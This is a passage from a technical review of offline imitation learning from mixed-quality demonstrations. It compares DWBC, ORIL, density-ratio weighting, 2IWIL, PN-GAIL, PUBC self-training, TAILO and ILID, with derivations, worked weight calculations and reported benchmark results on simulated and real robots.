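H is squared because errors compound. Adding N_S pool trajectories and cloning everything equally replaces N_E with N_E + N_S, up to a logarithmic factor, but it also adds a term equal to the pool's share of the data times the difference in return between the expert and the policy that produced the pool. More data of the same kind does not shrink that term. They construct a task in which the loss is that large, because the learner copies the pool's bad action in a state where the expert took a good one.

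With density-ratio weights the extra term disappears, and the bound becomes

|S|H²/(N_E + N_S/μ),

where μ is the largest ratio between how often the expert reaches a state and acts there and how often the pool's policy does the same. Suppose there are 7 trusted trajectories and 1,000 in the pool, and the pool's policy does everything the expert does at least a tenth as often. Then μ is at most 10, and the pool is worth at least 100 expert trajectories. If the pool never contains some part of the expert's behaviour, μ is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

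The theorem also assumes that the expert always chooses the same action in a given state at a given time step, and that the scorer uses fixed features that separate expert-like pairs from the others by a clear margin. It further requires the user to know a threshold, δ, below which to discard weights. Li and colleagues set δ to zero in their experiments, so they discarded no weights, and this worked well. They have no general procedure for finding suitable features, though their neural networks usually learned adequate ones.

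They also prove that if the scorer stores a separate value for every pair, the method reduces to cloning the trusted set alone, as it does with a scorer that memorises its data. The pool therefore helps only because the scorer treats different pairs as similar.

*How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* argues that this sort of similarity is too narrow because, when expert data are scarce, methods that look for behaviour resembling the expert's can't use the many pool examples that deviate from it. A robot may do well by taking a route to the goal that no trusted recording shows. One way to credit such behaviour is to learn a reward, label the whole pool with it and then apply reinforcement learning, but the paper considers this very difficult.

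### Using the score as a reward

In Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL), Żołna and colleagues train a scorer on states alone, use its output as the reward at every recorded step, and then run offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings without new trials. A scorer that ignores actions is a problem when its scores directly set the cloning weights, but in ORIL a second network, the critic, learns which actions lead to high-scoring states.

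The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The policy still trains by cloning, with a yes-or-no weight:

f(s, a) = 1 if Q(s, a) > Q(s, a′), and 0 otherwise,

where a′ is an action sampled from the current policy in the same state. If a recorded push moves a block towards its target and the policy's own push would move it away, the policy copies the recorded one, even if no trusted demonstration contains anything like it. The threshold applies to the action's estimated consequences, so the same recording can have a weight of 1 early in training and 0 once the policy has learned something better.

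Żołna and colleagues tested ORIL on four tasks with a simulated robot arm, each with 8,000 recorded episodes, about a quarter of them successful. With a PU scorer, ORIL had a return of 214 on the sliding task and 257 on the stacking task, compared with 181 and 210 for the better of the two simple cloning methods. With an uncorrected scorer, it got 173 and 232, so the PU loss helped on both tasks. A version that instead used the constraint on early frames described in the previous section got 224 and 178. With the true reward, the same reinforcement learning method got 312 and 300.

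These conditions favoured PU learning. The trusted set was a random sixteenth of the successful episodes, so by design it was representative of the successes in the pool. It also contained well over a hundred episodes for each task. The results are averages over only three training runs.

ORIL also performed fairly well with additional bad data. For four other simulated tasks, Żołna and colleagues doubled the dataset by adding episodes from poor policies to the pool. On a walking task, the return from cloning everything fell from 396 to 248, while ORIL's barely changed, from 829 to 836. On a humanoid running task, however, ORIL's return fell by 27 per cent.

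The critic is the weak point because it has to estimate the value of actions that the policy chooses but that may not appear in the recordings, and no new trials correct estimates that are too high. It also slows training. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, 500,000 training steps took 8 hours 40 minutes with ORIL and 52 minutes with plain cloning.

### Discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning

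Xu and colleagues' own method, discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC), has no critic. It trains only a scorer and a policy and converts the scores directly into cloning weights, so the same number of steps took 1 hour 44 minutes.

The scorer receives the state, the action and log π(a|s), the log-probability that the current policy gives to that action. A later section covers the feedback this creates between policy and scorer. The first layer processes the state and action in one group of 128 units and log π in another group of 128. This separation keeps log π, a single number, from having too little influence beside the dozens of numbers that describe the state. Both groups feed into a shared layer.

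At each training step, the program draws examples from both the trusted set and the pool. It computes log π for each pair, runs the scorer and updates the policy by weighted cloning. Every hundredth step, it also updates the scorer by minimising the PU risk without a floor, with η fixed at 0.5. The weights are

pool pair: 1/(1 − d)

trusted pair: α − η/(d(1 − d)),

with α set to 7.5 and d clipped to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. The policy's loss is the weighted average of −log π(a|s) over the trusted set plus the weighted average over the pool.

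### Where the weights come from

Xu and colleagues derive these weights from an adversarial argument. The scorer takes log π as an input, so changing the policy changes the scorer's loss. They train the policy partly to increase that loss, reasoning that a scorer trained against the worst case should be more robust.

By the chain rule, the effect on the scorer's loss of a small change in log π at one pair is the product of two factors:

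(change in loss per unit of d) × (change in d per unit of log π).

The first factor comes from the PU risk. It is 1/(1 − d) for a pool pair and −η/(d(1 − d)) for a trusted pair. Xu and colleagues treat the second factor as unknown and drop it. Dropping it would be harmless if it were the same positive number everywhere, since it would then only change the scale. But it is close to zero for any pair where the scorer's output barely depends on log π, and it could be negative for others, in which case the simplified rule pushes the policy the wrong way. Standard software can compute this factor for any given scorer network, so it need not remain unknown.

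The derivation next applies a stationarity condition, which requires the slope to be zero, as it is at a maximum. Xu and colleagues relax this by requiring only that the slopes sum to zero over all pairs, so a large positive slope at one pair can cancel a large negative one at another. A zero slope can also mark a minimum or a saddle point. Xu and colleagues choose the sign of the resulting loss so that each step goes uphill, but this does not guarantee that training reaches a maximum.

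The derived term raises the probability of the pool's actions and lowers that of the trusted ones. On its own it has no minimum, because the policy can reduce it indefinitely by making trusted actions less likely. The ordinary cloning loss on the trusted set, multiplied by α, has to outweigh this. Xu and colleagues require α ≥ 1, but with η at 0.5 and α at 1, the weight of a trusted pair would be at most −1, and the policy would learn to avoid the expert's actions. The weight is positive over the whole clipped range only if α is above about 5.6, which their setting of 7.5 satisfies.

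The pool weight rises with the score, as a useful weight should, but the derivation gives little reason to prefer 1/(1 − d) to other rising functions. Xu and colleagues mention a threshold at 0.5 and an exponential weight as alternatives but report no comparison with either. Li and colleagues point out that weights of this kind may fail to recover the expert's policy even with unlimited data. The A, B, C table shows why, since C still gets 26 per cent of the weight even though good demonstrators never produce it.

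### What the weights amount to

The figures in this subsection are calculations from the printed formulas and the published dataset sizes, not measurements by Xu and colleagues.

| Score, d | Weight of a pool pair | Weight of a trusted pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.94 |

Pool weights run from 1.11 to 10, so even the worst pairs influence the policy. This would be true without clipping, because 1/(1 − d) is at least 1 even for a score of zero. Clipping stops the best pairs from counting more than nine times as much as the worst. Oddly, the trusted weights are highest when the scorer is uncertain, and they are the same for a pair it confidently accepts as for one it confidently rejects.

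A ninefold advantage in weight is small when bad pairs outnumber good ones by hundreds to one. Suppose a perfect scorer gives 0.9 to every expert pair and 0.1 to every random one. In the HalfCheetah "exp-rand-30" pool, the 3,000 expert pairs have a total weight of 30,000 and the random pairs about 1,111,000, so the expert pairs have about 2.6 per cent of the pool's weight. The corresponding Hopper pool also has 3,000 expert pairs but only 24,723 pairs in total, so its expert pairs have about 55 per cent of the weight.

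Subtracting 1 from each pool weight would give d/(1 − d), which ranges from 0.11 to 9. This would raise the good share on HalfCheetah from 2.6 to about 20 per cent.

The trusted set compensates for much of this. The loss averages over the trusted set and the pool separately, so the 7,000 trusted HalfCheetah pairs get more total weight than the million pool pairs. Across the trusted set and the pool, good data carry about 64 per cent of the weight on HalfCheetah and 76 per cent on Hopper. But nearly all of the HalfCheetah figure comes from the trusted set. On HalfCheetah, one trusted pair counts as much as 28 equally good pool pairs, so the policy learns little from the expert trajectories the scorer found in the pool.

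The Hopper's overall figure also does not reflect a problem at the start of its episodes, where the random data are concentrated. At the first step, the pool has 3 expert pairs and 1,000 random ones. Even with perfect scores and the trusted set included, good data carry only about 7 per cent of the weight at that step. A policy trained this way should start almost at random, yet DWBC scored 87.2 on this dataset. The training code may suppress low-scoring pairs more strongly than the printed formula does. The Hopper may also be able to recover from a few poor movements at the start.

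### Results on simulated robots

Xu and colleagues tested DWBC on 36 datasets. Twelve of these combined expert and random trajectories for simulated walking and running robots. Another twelve used the same robots but contained trajectories of varying quality, with the trusted ones drawn from the top 5 per cent by return. The remaining twelve were for a simulated hand that manipulates objects, and mixed expert trajectories with those of a policy that scores close to zero.

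They count DWBC as best on 27 of the 36, including 21 of the 24 with a sharp divide between good and bad. Their count implies 6 of the 12 with graded quality, but the printed averages give 5. Some of the gains were large. On the Hopper test from the first section, DWBC scored 86.7, against 24.2 for cloning the single trusted trajectory. On a pen-turning task with ten trusted trajectories and 90 more expert ones hidden in the pool, it scored 93.4, against 40.5 for cloning the trusted set.

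Weighting can also do worse than ignoring the pool. In one test where the hand had to open a door, cloning the 70 trusted trajectories scored 31.0 and DWBC scored 5.2. The trusted-only score had a standard deviation of 26.9 across the five training runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The proportion of bad data doesn't explain the loss, because DWBC slightly beat trusted-only cloning in the hammer and ball-moving tests, where the pools had the same size and composition.

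On graded pools, ORIL had the highest average on four of the twelve datasets, including all three for a two-legged walker. A graded pool contains many trajectories that are neither expert nor useless, and a critic can pick out the actions in them that lead to better results. But ORIL often failed when the rest of the pool was random. It scored 9.8 on HalfCheetah "exp-rand-30", well below both trusted-only cloning and DWBC. Xu and colleagues wrote their own version of ORIL because they found no public code, so the original might have done better.

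Li and colleagues later compared DWBC with density-ratio weighting on four simulated robots and five Atari games. The trusted set for each robot was a single expert trajectory. The "mostly good" robot pools came from the training history of an agent that soon reached expert level, and the Atari ones came from earlier in the expert agent's training. The "noisy" pools contained recordings in which random actions had replaced the real ones. For the robots, 5 of 15 expert trajectories were altered this way. The table gives average scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

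| Method | Robots, mostly good pool | Robots, noisy pool | Atari, mostly good pool | Atari, noisy pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone the trusted set | 38 | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| Clone everything | 92 | 35 | 50 | 27 |
| DWBC | 44 | 62 | 7 | 16 |
| Density-ratio weights | 94 | 69 | 50 | 36 |

DWBC helped on the noisy robot data but made little use of the good robot pool, probably in part because it averages the trusted set and the pool separately. If nearly everything in the pool is expert behaviour, the ideal score at η = 0.5 is about 0.5, so a trusted pair has weight 5.5 and a pool pair has weight 2. With separate averaging, the trusted trajectory then gets about 73 per cent of the total weight, even if it has 1,000 pairs and the pool has a million. This calculation assumes that Li and colleagues kept the published settings. The explanation fits their results on three of the four robots, where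 DWBC stayed close to trusted-only cloning, but not on Atari, where DWBC did much worse than trusted-only cloning.

The density-ratio method avoids this imbalance because it gives identical pairs the same weight whichever file they come from. In these averages, it was never clearly worse than the better of the two simple cloning methods. However, its inventors ran the test, and they had more reason to tune their own method than DWBC. On an image classification task in the same paper, the density-ratio method and DWBC were much closer, at 85.2 and 84.8 per cent accuracy. Training on the trusted data alone gave 84.1 per cent.

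Li and colleagues suggest that the same reweighting could help select supplementary training data for language models when expert data for a task are scarce, but they did not test this.

### Weighting 10,000 teleoperated episodes

*Dexora* applies DWBC's weights to a physical robot with 36 joints across two arms and two five-fingered hands. Zhang and colleagues recorded 10,000 remote-controlled demonstrations, 50 for each of 200 tasks.

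The trusted set is chosen by a mostly automatic procedure. It ranks all episodes by average acceleration and again by average jerk, then keeps those in the smoothest 20 per cent of both lists, which is about 18 per cent of the data. The robot then replays each of these episodes without reacting to what it sees. Those in which it completes the task without a collision, about 15 per cent of all episodes, form the trusted set, and the rest of the data forms the pool. Zhang and colleagues apply the smoothness test to whole episodes because a clip in which the robot barely moves would pass easily but contain nothing worth learning.

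The policy first trains on 100,000 simulated trajectories and then stays frozen while the scorer trains. The scorer rates short clips using their camera images, joint positions, instruction and actions. It also receives a substitute for log π, because the policy is a diffusion model, which does not directly give an action's probability. The substitute measures how accurately the policy can remove noise added to the recorded actions. The policy should do this more accurately for actions it would itself produce.

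Zhang and colleagues describe the scorer's loss as positive-unlabelled, but the formula they print is

η E_p[−log d] + E_u[−log(1 − d)],

with η = 0.5. It lacks the third term, which subtracts the good examples from the pool, so it is the uncorrected loss with less emphasis on the trusted set. In principle, the ranking stays correct but the weights become less distinct. If half the pool were good and never resembled the bad half, the ideal score for a good clip would be 0.5 instead of 1. Its weight in the pool would be 2, less than twice the 1.11 of a bad clip.

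After scoring, the policy trains on all the real recordings, with each clip's error multiplied by its weight. The success rate with the weights was 95 per cent, up from 85 without them, for putting a toy corn cob on a plate, and 80 per cent, up from 55, for lifting a basket with both hands. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gains are two extra successes with the corn cob and five with the basket. If the two basket policies were equally good, a difference of five or more successes would occur by chance about one time in six.

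The robot also moved more smoothly, with average acceleration falling by more than 40 per cent on both tasks. This was expected because smoothness was part of the definition of a good episode. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a policy trained on only the clean 15 per cent of the real data, so the experiment cannot show how much the scorer contributed to the smoothness and replay results.

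### Choosing which goals to practise

Yang and Pajarinen use PU weights for a different purpose, to train a policy that can pursue many goals. Such a policy learns from triples of state, action and goal. Pairing a recorded state and action with a random goal from elsewhere in the data creates extra triples, but many of these goals are impossible to reach from that state. Training on triples with unreachable goals makes the policy worse.

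Trusted examples require no extra labelling here. If a robot hand turned a block to some position later in a trajectory, that position was reachable from the earlier state. Random pairings of states and goals form the unlabelled pool. The trusted examples are not a random sample of reachable goals, though, because they leave out every goal that the robot could reach only by combining parts of different trajectories.

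The scorer reduces this bias because its only input is the critic's value for the triple, which reflects how many steps the policy should need to reach the goal. A goal from another trajectory therefore gets the same score as a trusted one if the critic assigns both the same value. The method then depends on the critic, whose values can be too low for reachable goals.

To allow for such errors, Yang and Pajarinen sample triples in proportion to e^d, where d is the score. This weight rises only from 1 to about 2.7 as d goes from 0 to 1, so they still sample a goal that looks unreachable at least 37 per cent as often as one that looks certain to be reachable. They deliberately accept some unreachable goals to avoid losing reachable ones.

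They added this sampling to several offline reinforcement learning methods, using recordings that were half expert and half random. With TD3BC, the score for turning a block about its vertical axis rose from 32.81 to 49.43. With MCQ, the score for pushing an object across a table hardly changed, from 37.95 to 38.14, perhaps because there was little room to improve.

Yang and Pajarinen conclude that weighting helps less when expert data are scarce, but their results depend on the task. On block turning, the gain from weighting TD3BC was 16.6 points when half the data came from experts and disappeared when only a tenth did. On pushing, the same reduction in expert data increased the gain from 6 points to nearly 24, because plain TD3BC fell to 4.63 while the weighted version still scored 28.30.

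## Spreading labels from the trusted set to the pool

The methods in the previous section use a scorer's output as a weight. Other methods turn it into new labels and train on those too. A few checked recordings can then influence thousands of unchecked ones, but any mistake in the process can also affect thousands. The new labels come from a model that predicts missing ratings, from a scorer that retrains on the recordings it has accepted, or from what happens later in the same recording.

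### Predicting missing confidence ratings

Two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL), by Wu and colleagues, starts from the confidence ratings mentioned earlier instead of a trusted set. A scorer trained on the rated state-action pairs predicts the confidence that each unrated pair came from an optimal policy. Adversarial imitation then trains a policy on the whole dataset, weighting each pair by its confidence.

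If every pair had a rating, the scorer could minimise the average of

r(−log d) + (1 − r)(−log(1 − d)),

which is lowest at d = r. To use the unrated pairs as well, Wu and colleagues rely on the rated ones being a random sample of the data. The average of −log(1 − d) should then be about the same in both groups, so they can shift a fraction β of that term from one group to the other:

R(d) = E_c[r(−log d) + (1 − r − β)(−log(1 − d))] + β E_u[−log(1 − d)].

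E_c is an average over rated pairs and E_u is an average over unrated ones. β is the unrated share of the data, which is 0.8 if a fifth of the pairs have ratings. The expected loss stays the same, but the estimate should be less noisy because it uses more data.

This loss has the same weakness as the PU risk. With β = 0.8, a rated pair with r = 0.6 contributes −0.6 log d + 0.4 log(1 − d), which falls without limit as d approaches 1. An unrated pair contributes only −0.8 log(1 − d), which is lowest at d = 0. These terms balance if the network gives similar pairs similar scores, but a network that has memorised which pairs have ratings will score the rated ones too high and the unrated ones too low. In early experiments, Wu and colleagues sometimes saw the estimated loss go negative, so they used the correction of Kiryo and colleagues.

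*PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also shifts part of the −log d term to the unrated pairs. An unrated pair then contributes −0.8 log d − 0.8 log(1 − d), which is lowest at 0.5, so a network that memorises no longer scores unrated pairs as bad. The average error of the predicted ratings fell on all six simulated control tasks, including from 0.213 to 0.056 on the Ant and from 0.132 to 0.014 on a two-legged walker. On a swimming robot it fell only from 0.362 to 0.286, which is less than the variation between training runs.

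Wu and colleagues tested 2IWIL on equal amounts of data from one optimal policy and two half-trained ones. A classifier standing in for a human rated a fifth of the pairs. 2IWIL clearly beat adversarial imitation without ratings on most tasks, and more unrated data improved it further. Random errors in the ratings made little difference on the Ant task, but these errors averaged zero, so they would tend to cancel out in training. If a rater consistently gives high marks to fast, sloppy work, the scorer will learn that preference and apply it to the unrated four fifths of the data.

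Wu and colleagues acknowledge that errors from the two steps can also compound. Their second method, IC-GAIL, avoids predicting ratings. It gets the bad part of the data by weighting each rated pair by 1 − r, mixes this with the policy's behaviour, and trains the policy until the mixture matches the whole dataset. If the bad part is the same in the mixture and the dataset, the policy's behaviour must match the good part. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL because the policy makes up only part of the mixture, so changing it has less effect on the scorer.

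### Frequent behaviour and good behaviour

In its second step, 2IWIL weights each pair by its confidence r divided by the average confidence. Liu and colleagues object that this favours whatever is frequent in the imperfect data. In their example, a state has two recorded actions. One has a confidence of 0.2 and appears five times as often as the other, which has a confidence of 0.8. The frequent action gets a total weight of 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, against 0.8 for the better one, so the scorer rates it as more expert-like.

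Whether this is a mistake depends on what the confidence r means. If r is the probability that the expert made the recording, then of every six recordings in that state, the expert made on average one of the five that show the frequent action and 0.8 of the one that shows the rare action. The expert therefore chooses the frequent action slightly more often, and 2IWIL copies the expert correctly. The objection holds if r measures quality, such as how much reward the action earned, because a policy should then prefer the better action, however rarely the demonstrators chose it.

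The remedy in PN-GAIL is to use each recorded pair as a bad example too, in proportion to 1 − r. The scorer minimises

E_π[−log(1 − d)] + E_data[r(−log d) + (1 − r)(−log(1 − d))],

where E_π is an average over the policy's own behaviour. The policy's reward is −log(1 − d), as in ordinary adversarial imitation. With an ideal scorer, this reward can never exceed −log(1 − r), however common the pair is in the data. That limit is 0.22 for the frequent action and 1.61 for the rare one. In 2IWIL the reward has no limit.

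If the dataset contains only the two actions and the policy currently picks them equally often, the ideal 2IWIL rewards are 0.75 for the frequent action and 0.64 for the better one. With PN-GAIL they are 0.13 and 0.22, so the better action gets the higher reward.

Liu and colleagues' clearest test used confidences of the second kind. The task was to swing up a pendulum, four fifths of the data came from a mediocre policy, and the confidence was the normalised reward. PN-GAIL learned a nearly optimal policy, while 2IWIL, IC-GAIL and plain adversarial imitation failed. PN-GAIL also had the highest returns on five locomotion tasks that used the ratings from Wu and colleagues' code. Performance fell when Liu and colleagues put the old rating predictor back, so part of the improvement came from the better predictor.

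When r is a true probability, the limit on reward can make the reward for a necessary movement too small. In the A, B, C example, only one in six B pairs came from a good demonstrator, so the reward for B could never exceed 0.18. If B is an easy reach that the task requires and everyone makes, the policy gets little credit for it just because bad demonstrators make it too.

### Self-training step by step

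Self-training needs no ratings. A scorer labels the pool, and the next scorer trains on those labels. PUBC, the filter that Wang, McCarthy and colleagues used to separate two experts with different habits, works as follows:

1. Take the trusted set as the good class.
2. Make an equally large bad class by mismatching states and actions, as described earlier, with seven kinds of mismatch in equal numbers.
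3. Train three classifiers, each on its own random sample of the good class and its own set of mismatches.
4. Average each classifier's scores over every trajectory in the pool.
5. Draw a histogram of these averages, fit a smooth curve to it, and put the threshold at the rightmost dip.
6. Accept a trajectory if at least two of the three classifiers put it above the threshold.
7. Replace the good class with the accepted trajectories and return to step 2 with new classifiers. Stop when membership changes by no more than 2 per cent between rounds.

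An ordinary cloning policy then trains on the final set, with equal weights.

The recorded pairs in the pool never serve as bad examples, so the loss needs no assumed share of good behaviour and no correction for good behaviour hidden in the pool. The threshold replaces the assumed share, and it relies on the histogram having two peaks, with the target expert's trajectories in the upper one. Wang and colleagues recommend changing the settings if the peaks don't separate within about three rounds. But two camera stations could also produce two peaks, and the threshold would then sort the recordings by station.

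Wang and colleagues published the counts for each round on a cube-lifting dataset with 1,198 trajectories from the target expert and 1,197 from other policies.

| Round | Expert trajectories accepted | Other trajectories accepted | Expert trajectories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 998 |
| 2 | 1,005 | 97 | 193 |
| 3 | 1,195 | 37 | 3 |
| 4 | 1,194 | 9 | 4 |

The first round was cautious and accepted only a sixth of the expert's trajectories. The second accepted most of them, but also 97 wrong ones, about 9 per cent of the accepted set. The next two rounds removed most of the wrong ones, because each round replaces the good class and a wrong trajectory can drop out again. Expert trajectories also outnumbered the others by ten to one in the accepted set, which probably helped because the classifiers mostly learned the expert's behaviour.

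The process is sensitive to its settings. A fixed threshold of 0.5 made it collapse on both real-robot datasets but made no difference on the simulated Humanoid. Using one classifier instead of three lowered accuracy on the real lifting data from 99.2 to 92.8 per cent. Reducing the trusted set from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent of the pool made training collapse on three of six datasets. For a pool the size of the one in the table, that is a reduction from about ten trusted trajectories to two or three.

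### Accuracy and policy scores

PUBC classified an average of 99.6 per cent of trajectories correctly across 12 datasets. Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative PU method averaged 88.3 per cent, and the version without the floor averaged 89.7. The gap was widest on the real lifting task, where PUBC got 99.2 per cent and the non-negative method 64.8. Both PU baselines used trajectory averaging, the adaptive threshold and the ensemble, as PUBC did.

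These baselines were seriously handicapped, however, because Wang and colleagues set the assumed share to 0.4 per cent, the size of the trusted set relative to the pool. The counts in the table imply that about half the lifting pool was good, so the setting was about 125 times too low. At that setting, the trusted examples have almost no influence on the loss. The printed formulas also average the bad-class loss over the artificial mismatches, whereas the PU risk uses the pool. The comparison shows that PUBC's filter is accurate, but it gives little evidence of how a correctly set PU risk would have performed.

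The policies trained on the filtered data also did well. On a scale with a maximum of 1, PUBC averaged 0.81 over the 12 datasets, compared with 0.73 for the weighted cloning method of Xu and colleagues and 0.46 for cloning the whole pool. But in several cases, keeping the trajectories with the highest returns worked just as well.

| Dataset | Top 10% by return | Top 50% by return | PUBC |
|---|---|---|---|
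| Lifting, real robot | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Pushing, real robot | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Pushing, simulated | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Ant, expert and weaker policy | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Humanoid, expert and weaker policy | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Score differences of about 0.05 may not be meaningful here. On the Ant data in the table, PUBC's labels were 100 per cent accurate, so its policy trained on essentially the expert's data alone. Yet it scored 0.79, while cloning the expert's data directly scored 0.84.

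Wang and colleagues say that filtering by return works only if the expert is much better than the others, the rewards are not too noisy and the user knows what fraction to keep. The expert-and-weaker datasets met these conditions, since exactly half of each came from the expert and the returns were far apart. The lifting data evidently did not, and PUBC scored twice as high as filtering by return on it.

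On the robot tasks, Wang and colleagues picked PUBC's trusted trajectories by return, so the method still relied on rewards. The results show that a few high-return trajectories can be a good starting point even when a larger set chosen the same way is not. They don't show how well PUBC would work if a person chose the trusted examples by watching.

### How errors compound

Half the trajectories in the lifting pool were good, which makes self-training much easier. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 trajectories with only 100 good ones, a scorer that accepts 90 per cent of the good trajectories and 5 per cent of the bad ones would accept 90 good and 45 bad. A third of the accepted set would be bad, and the next round would train on it. The scorer would still be 94.5 per cent accurate, but accuracy is a poor guide here because rejecting everything would be 90 per cent accurate. If half the pool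 were good, the same scorer would accept 450 good trajectories and 25 bad ones, so only about 5 per cent of the accepted set would be bad.

The effect of the 45 bad trajectories depends on whether they have something in common. If they are all bad in different ways, the next scorer may learn no pattern from them and reject them. But suppose 90 of the 900 bad trajectories make the same mistake, setting a cup down just short of the shelf, and the first scorer accepted 45 of these and no other bad ones.

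An ideal second scorer, which compares the accepted set with the pool, ranks each kind of trajectory by the share the first round accepted. That share was 90 per cent for good trajectories, 50 per cent for near misses and zero for the rest. The widest gap is between 50 per cent and zero, so a threshold placed there accepts all 100 good trajectories and all 90 near misses, making 47 per cent of the new accepted set bad.

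In the third round, the accepted set contains every good trajectory and every near miss, so training gives the scorer no basis for ranking one kind above the other. A higher threshold could still have separated them in the second round, but no threshold can now. The scorer accepts the same 190 trajectories again, so the algorithm reports that it has converged.

Convergence means only that the scorer reproduces the labels it trained on. The scorer can converge on the correct set, but also on a set that includes every near miss, or on the set of all recordings made in morning light. PUBC did converge on nearly the right set, but Wang and colleagues know this because the contest organisers gave them the true labels afterwards.

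### What limits drift

Systems that extract facts from text have long had the same problem, known as semantic drift. A system that learns names of cities from a few examples may accept one wrong name, learn phrases that appear with it, and use those to find more wrong names. Common defences are to accept only a few new items per round and to require agreement between methods that make different kinds of mistake.

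PUBC's three classifiers offer only part of that protection. If each were wrong about 10 per cent of trajectories, independently of the others, a majority vote would be wrong about only 2.8 per cent. But all three learn from samples of the same accepted set, so they will make the same errors on near misses. The errors would overlap less if one scorer were given only the arm's motion and another only the final camera image, and the second might detect that the cup is not on the shelf.

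Another defence is to keep the original trusted set in every round and give it a fixed share of the weight. In the invented example, suppose the trusted set represents good behaviour well and makes up half the weight of the good class in the third round, while the 190 accepted trajectories make up the rest. The ratio of good-class density to pool density is then about 7.6 for good trajectories and 2.6 for near misses, so a threshold can separate them again. PUBC lacks this defence because it replaces the trusted set. If there are few trusted examples, though, a flexible network could memorise them and lose the benefit.

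A related problem offers some evidence on how much the starting labels matter. *RoboAtom* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels which skill a robot is using at each moment, such as picking up or placing, in 1.45 million recordings. Careful labelling by hand costs about $100 per hour of video, so the team labels a few runs of each task by hand and copies the labels to the other runs, using signals such as the gripper opening or the arm pausing to find where each skill begins and ends.

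In manual checks, 80.5 per cent of recordings were labelled entirely correctly when the hand-labelled runs of a task agreed on the sequence of skills, compared with 57.4 per cent when they disagreed. For single segments, the figures were 87.6 and 79.5 per cent. The disagreement may not explain all of the difference, because hand-labelled runs can disagree when people perform a task in different ways, and such tasks are probably harder to label by any method.

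Wei and colleagues also found that one mistake in a hand-labelled run could spread to many recordings of the same task. Comparing the hand-labelled runs helped them catch some of these mistakes, but this can't reveal a mistake that every run shares. When runs disagreed, they checked them by hand a second time, and they hold back data until at least 75 per cent of sampled recordings are entirely correct.

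These labels describe what the robot is doing, which is easier to see than how well it is doing it. The same check would still take little effort for a small trusted set. If two people disagree about which of 20 recordings are good, it makes sense to resolve the disagreement before copying their labels to thousands of others.

### Crediting actions by what follows

Two other methods use time to spread labels within a recording, and neither retrains a scorer on trajectories it has accepted as good. In TAILO, by Yan and colleagues, the trusted set contains only expert states, without actions, and may contain only examples of the finished task.

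TAILO first picks out trajectories that are almost certainly bad. It doesn't pick out certainly good ones, because a trajectory with one useful stretch may have a mediocre average score, whereas an irrelevant trajectory is likely to score low throughout. Labelling only bad trajectories also prevents the spiral in the invented example, since no doubtful trajectory joins the good class. TAILO is unlikely to label good trajectories as bad when good behaviour is as rare as in Yan and colleagues' main locomotion pools. Their results changed little unless they made the bad set much smaller, for example by cutting it from 80 per cent of the pool to 30.

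A second scorer, trained on the expert states and these bad examples, then rates every state in the pool. The cloning weight of the action at step i is

w_i = the sum over j = 0, 1, 2, … of γʲ · [d(s_{i+j}) / (1 − d(s_{i+j}))]^1.25.

A state that scores 0.9 adds about 15.6 to the sum, and one that scores 0.1 adds 0.06. The discount γ is usually 0.998, so a state 500 steps ahead still counts for 37 per cent of its value. This helps at the start of an episode, where good and bad trajectories look too similar for the scorer to separate. Early states in good trajectories still get large weights because later states score highly.

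Yan and colleagues tested this by cutting the middle out of the one trusted trajectory. In the most extreme cases, they kept only the first state and the last 100 states, or the first 100 states and the last state. The policies often did about as well as with the complete trajectory. Performance was much worse with γ set to zero, which removes all credit for later states. Setting γ to 0.95 was also more likely to fail, since a state 100 steps ahead then gets only 0.6 per cent of its full weight.

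This kind of credit goes to every action that came before a good state, including mistakes. Suppose an operator knocks over a cup, takes 100 steps to set it upright and then finishes the task perfectly. At γ = 0.998, the knock gets about 82 per cent of the weight of a good action, so the policy learns to copy it almost as strongly. This does little harm if most other recordings show the right action in that state, but it could matter if few do.

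TAILO treats the last state of a recording as if it continued forever, so that state counts as much as about 500 ordinary steps. This is sensible when recordings end with the task either done or failed. But if someone stops recording just before the robot drops the cup, every action in the recording gets credit even though the task failed.

ILID, the method in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, selects the actions that lead up to each expert-like state in the pool. It does this because a policy in an unfamiliar state is usually better off returning to familiar states than acting at random.

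The selected actions can conflict with the expert's. A novice may go from one expert state to another by a worse action, and cloning it would teach the policy the wrong action in a state where the right one is known. ILID therefore uses the selected actions only in states that don't look like the expert's. Elsewhere it relies on the density-ratio weights from the previous section. In experiments without this restriction, training became unstable and ineffective.

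They also prove a bound for a simple case, in which the environment is deterministic and one recorded action leads from an unfamiliar starting state to one where the expert started. With enough such recordings and n expert trajectories, the gap between the expert's return and the policy's is at most of order √(|S|/n), where |S| is the number of states. For plain cloning in the same setting, the bound is |S|H/n, which grows with the episode length H. The improved bound assumes that the expert earns about the same from every starting state. The theorem doesn't cover longer paths back to the expert's states, which the practical method also uses.

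In experiments with few expert trajectories and 1,000 poor ones, ILID had the highest average score on 20 of 21 tasks. Its advantage was largest on navigation tasks. In the biggest of three mazes, it scored 39.8, while the next best method scored 4.8. The exception was the Hopper task, where ILID scored 68.9 and the method of Xu and colleagues scored 78.3. As the number of steps selected before each expert state increased to 100, the results improved at first and then changed little.

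Reaching an expert state is good evidence only if the state description includes everything that matters. If it records a cup's position but not its speed, a cup flung onto the shelf passes through the same state as one placed there gently. If it leaves out the other objects on the table, a path that knocks them over looks as good as a careful one. ILID also has no pool data to select when only the expert reaches expert states, as might happen in a task with a difficult first step. The ILID paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests adding prior information about the quality of the pool.

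## Scorers that overfit, and scorers trained together with the policy

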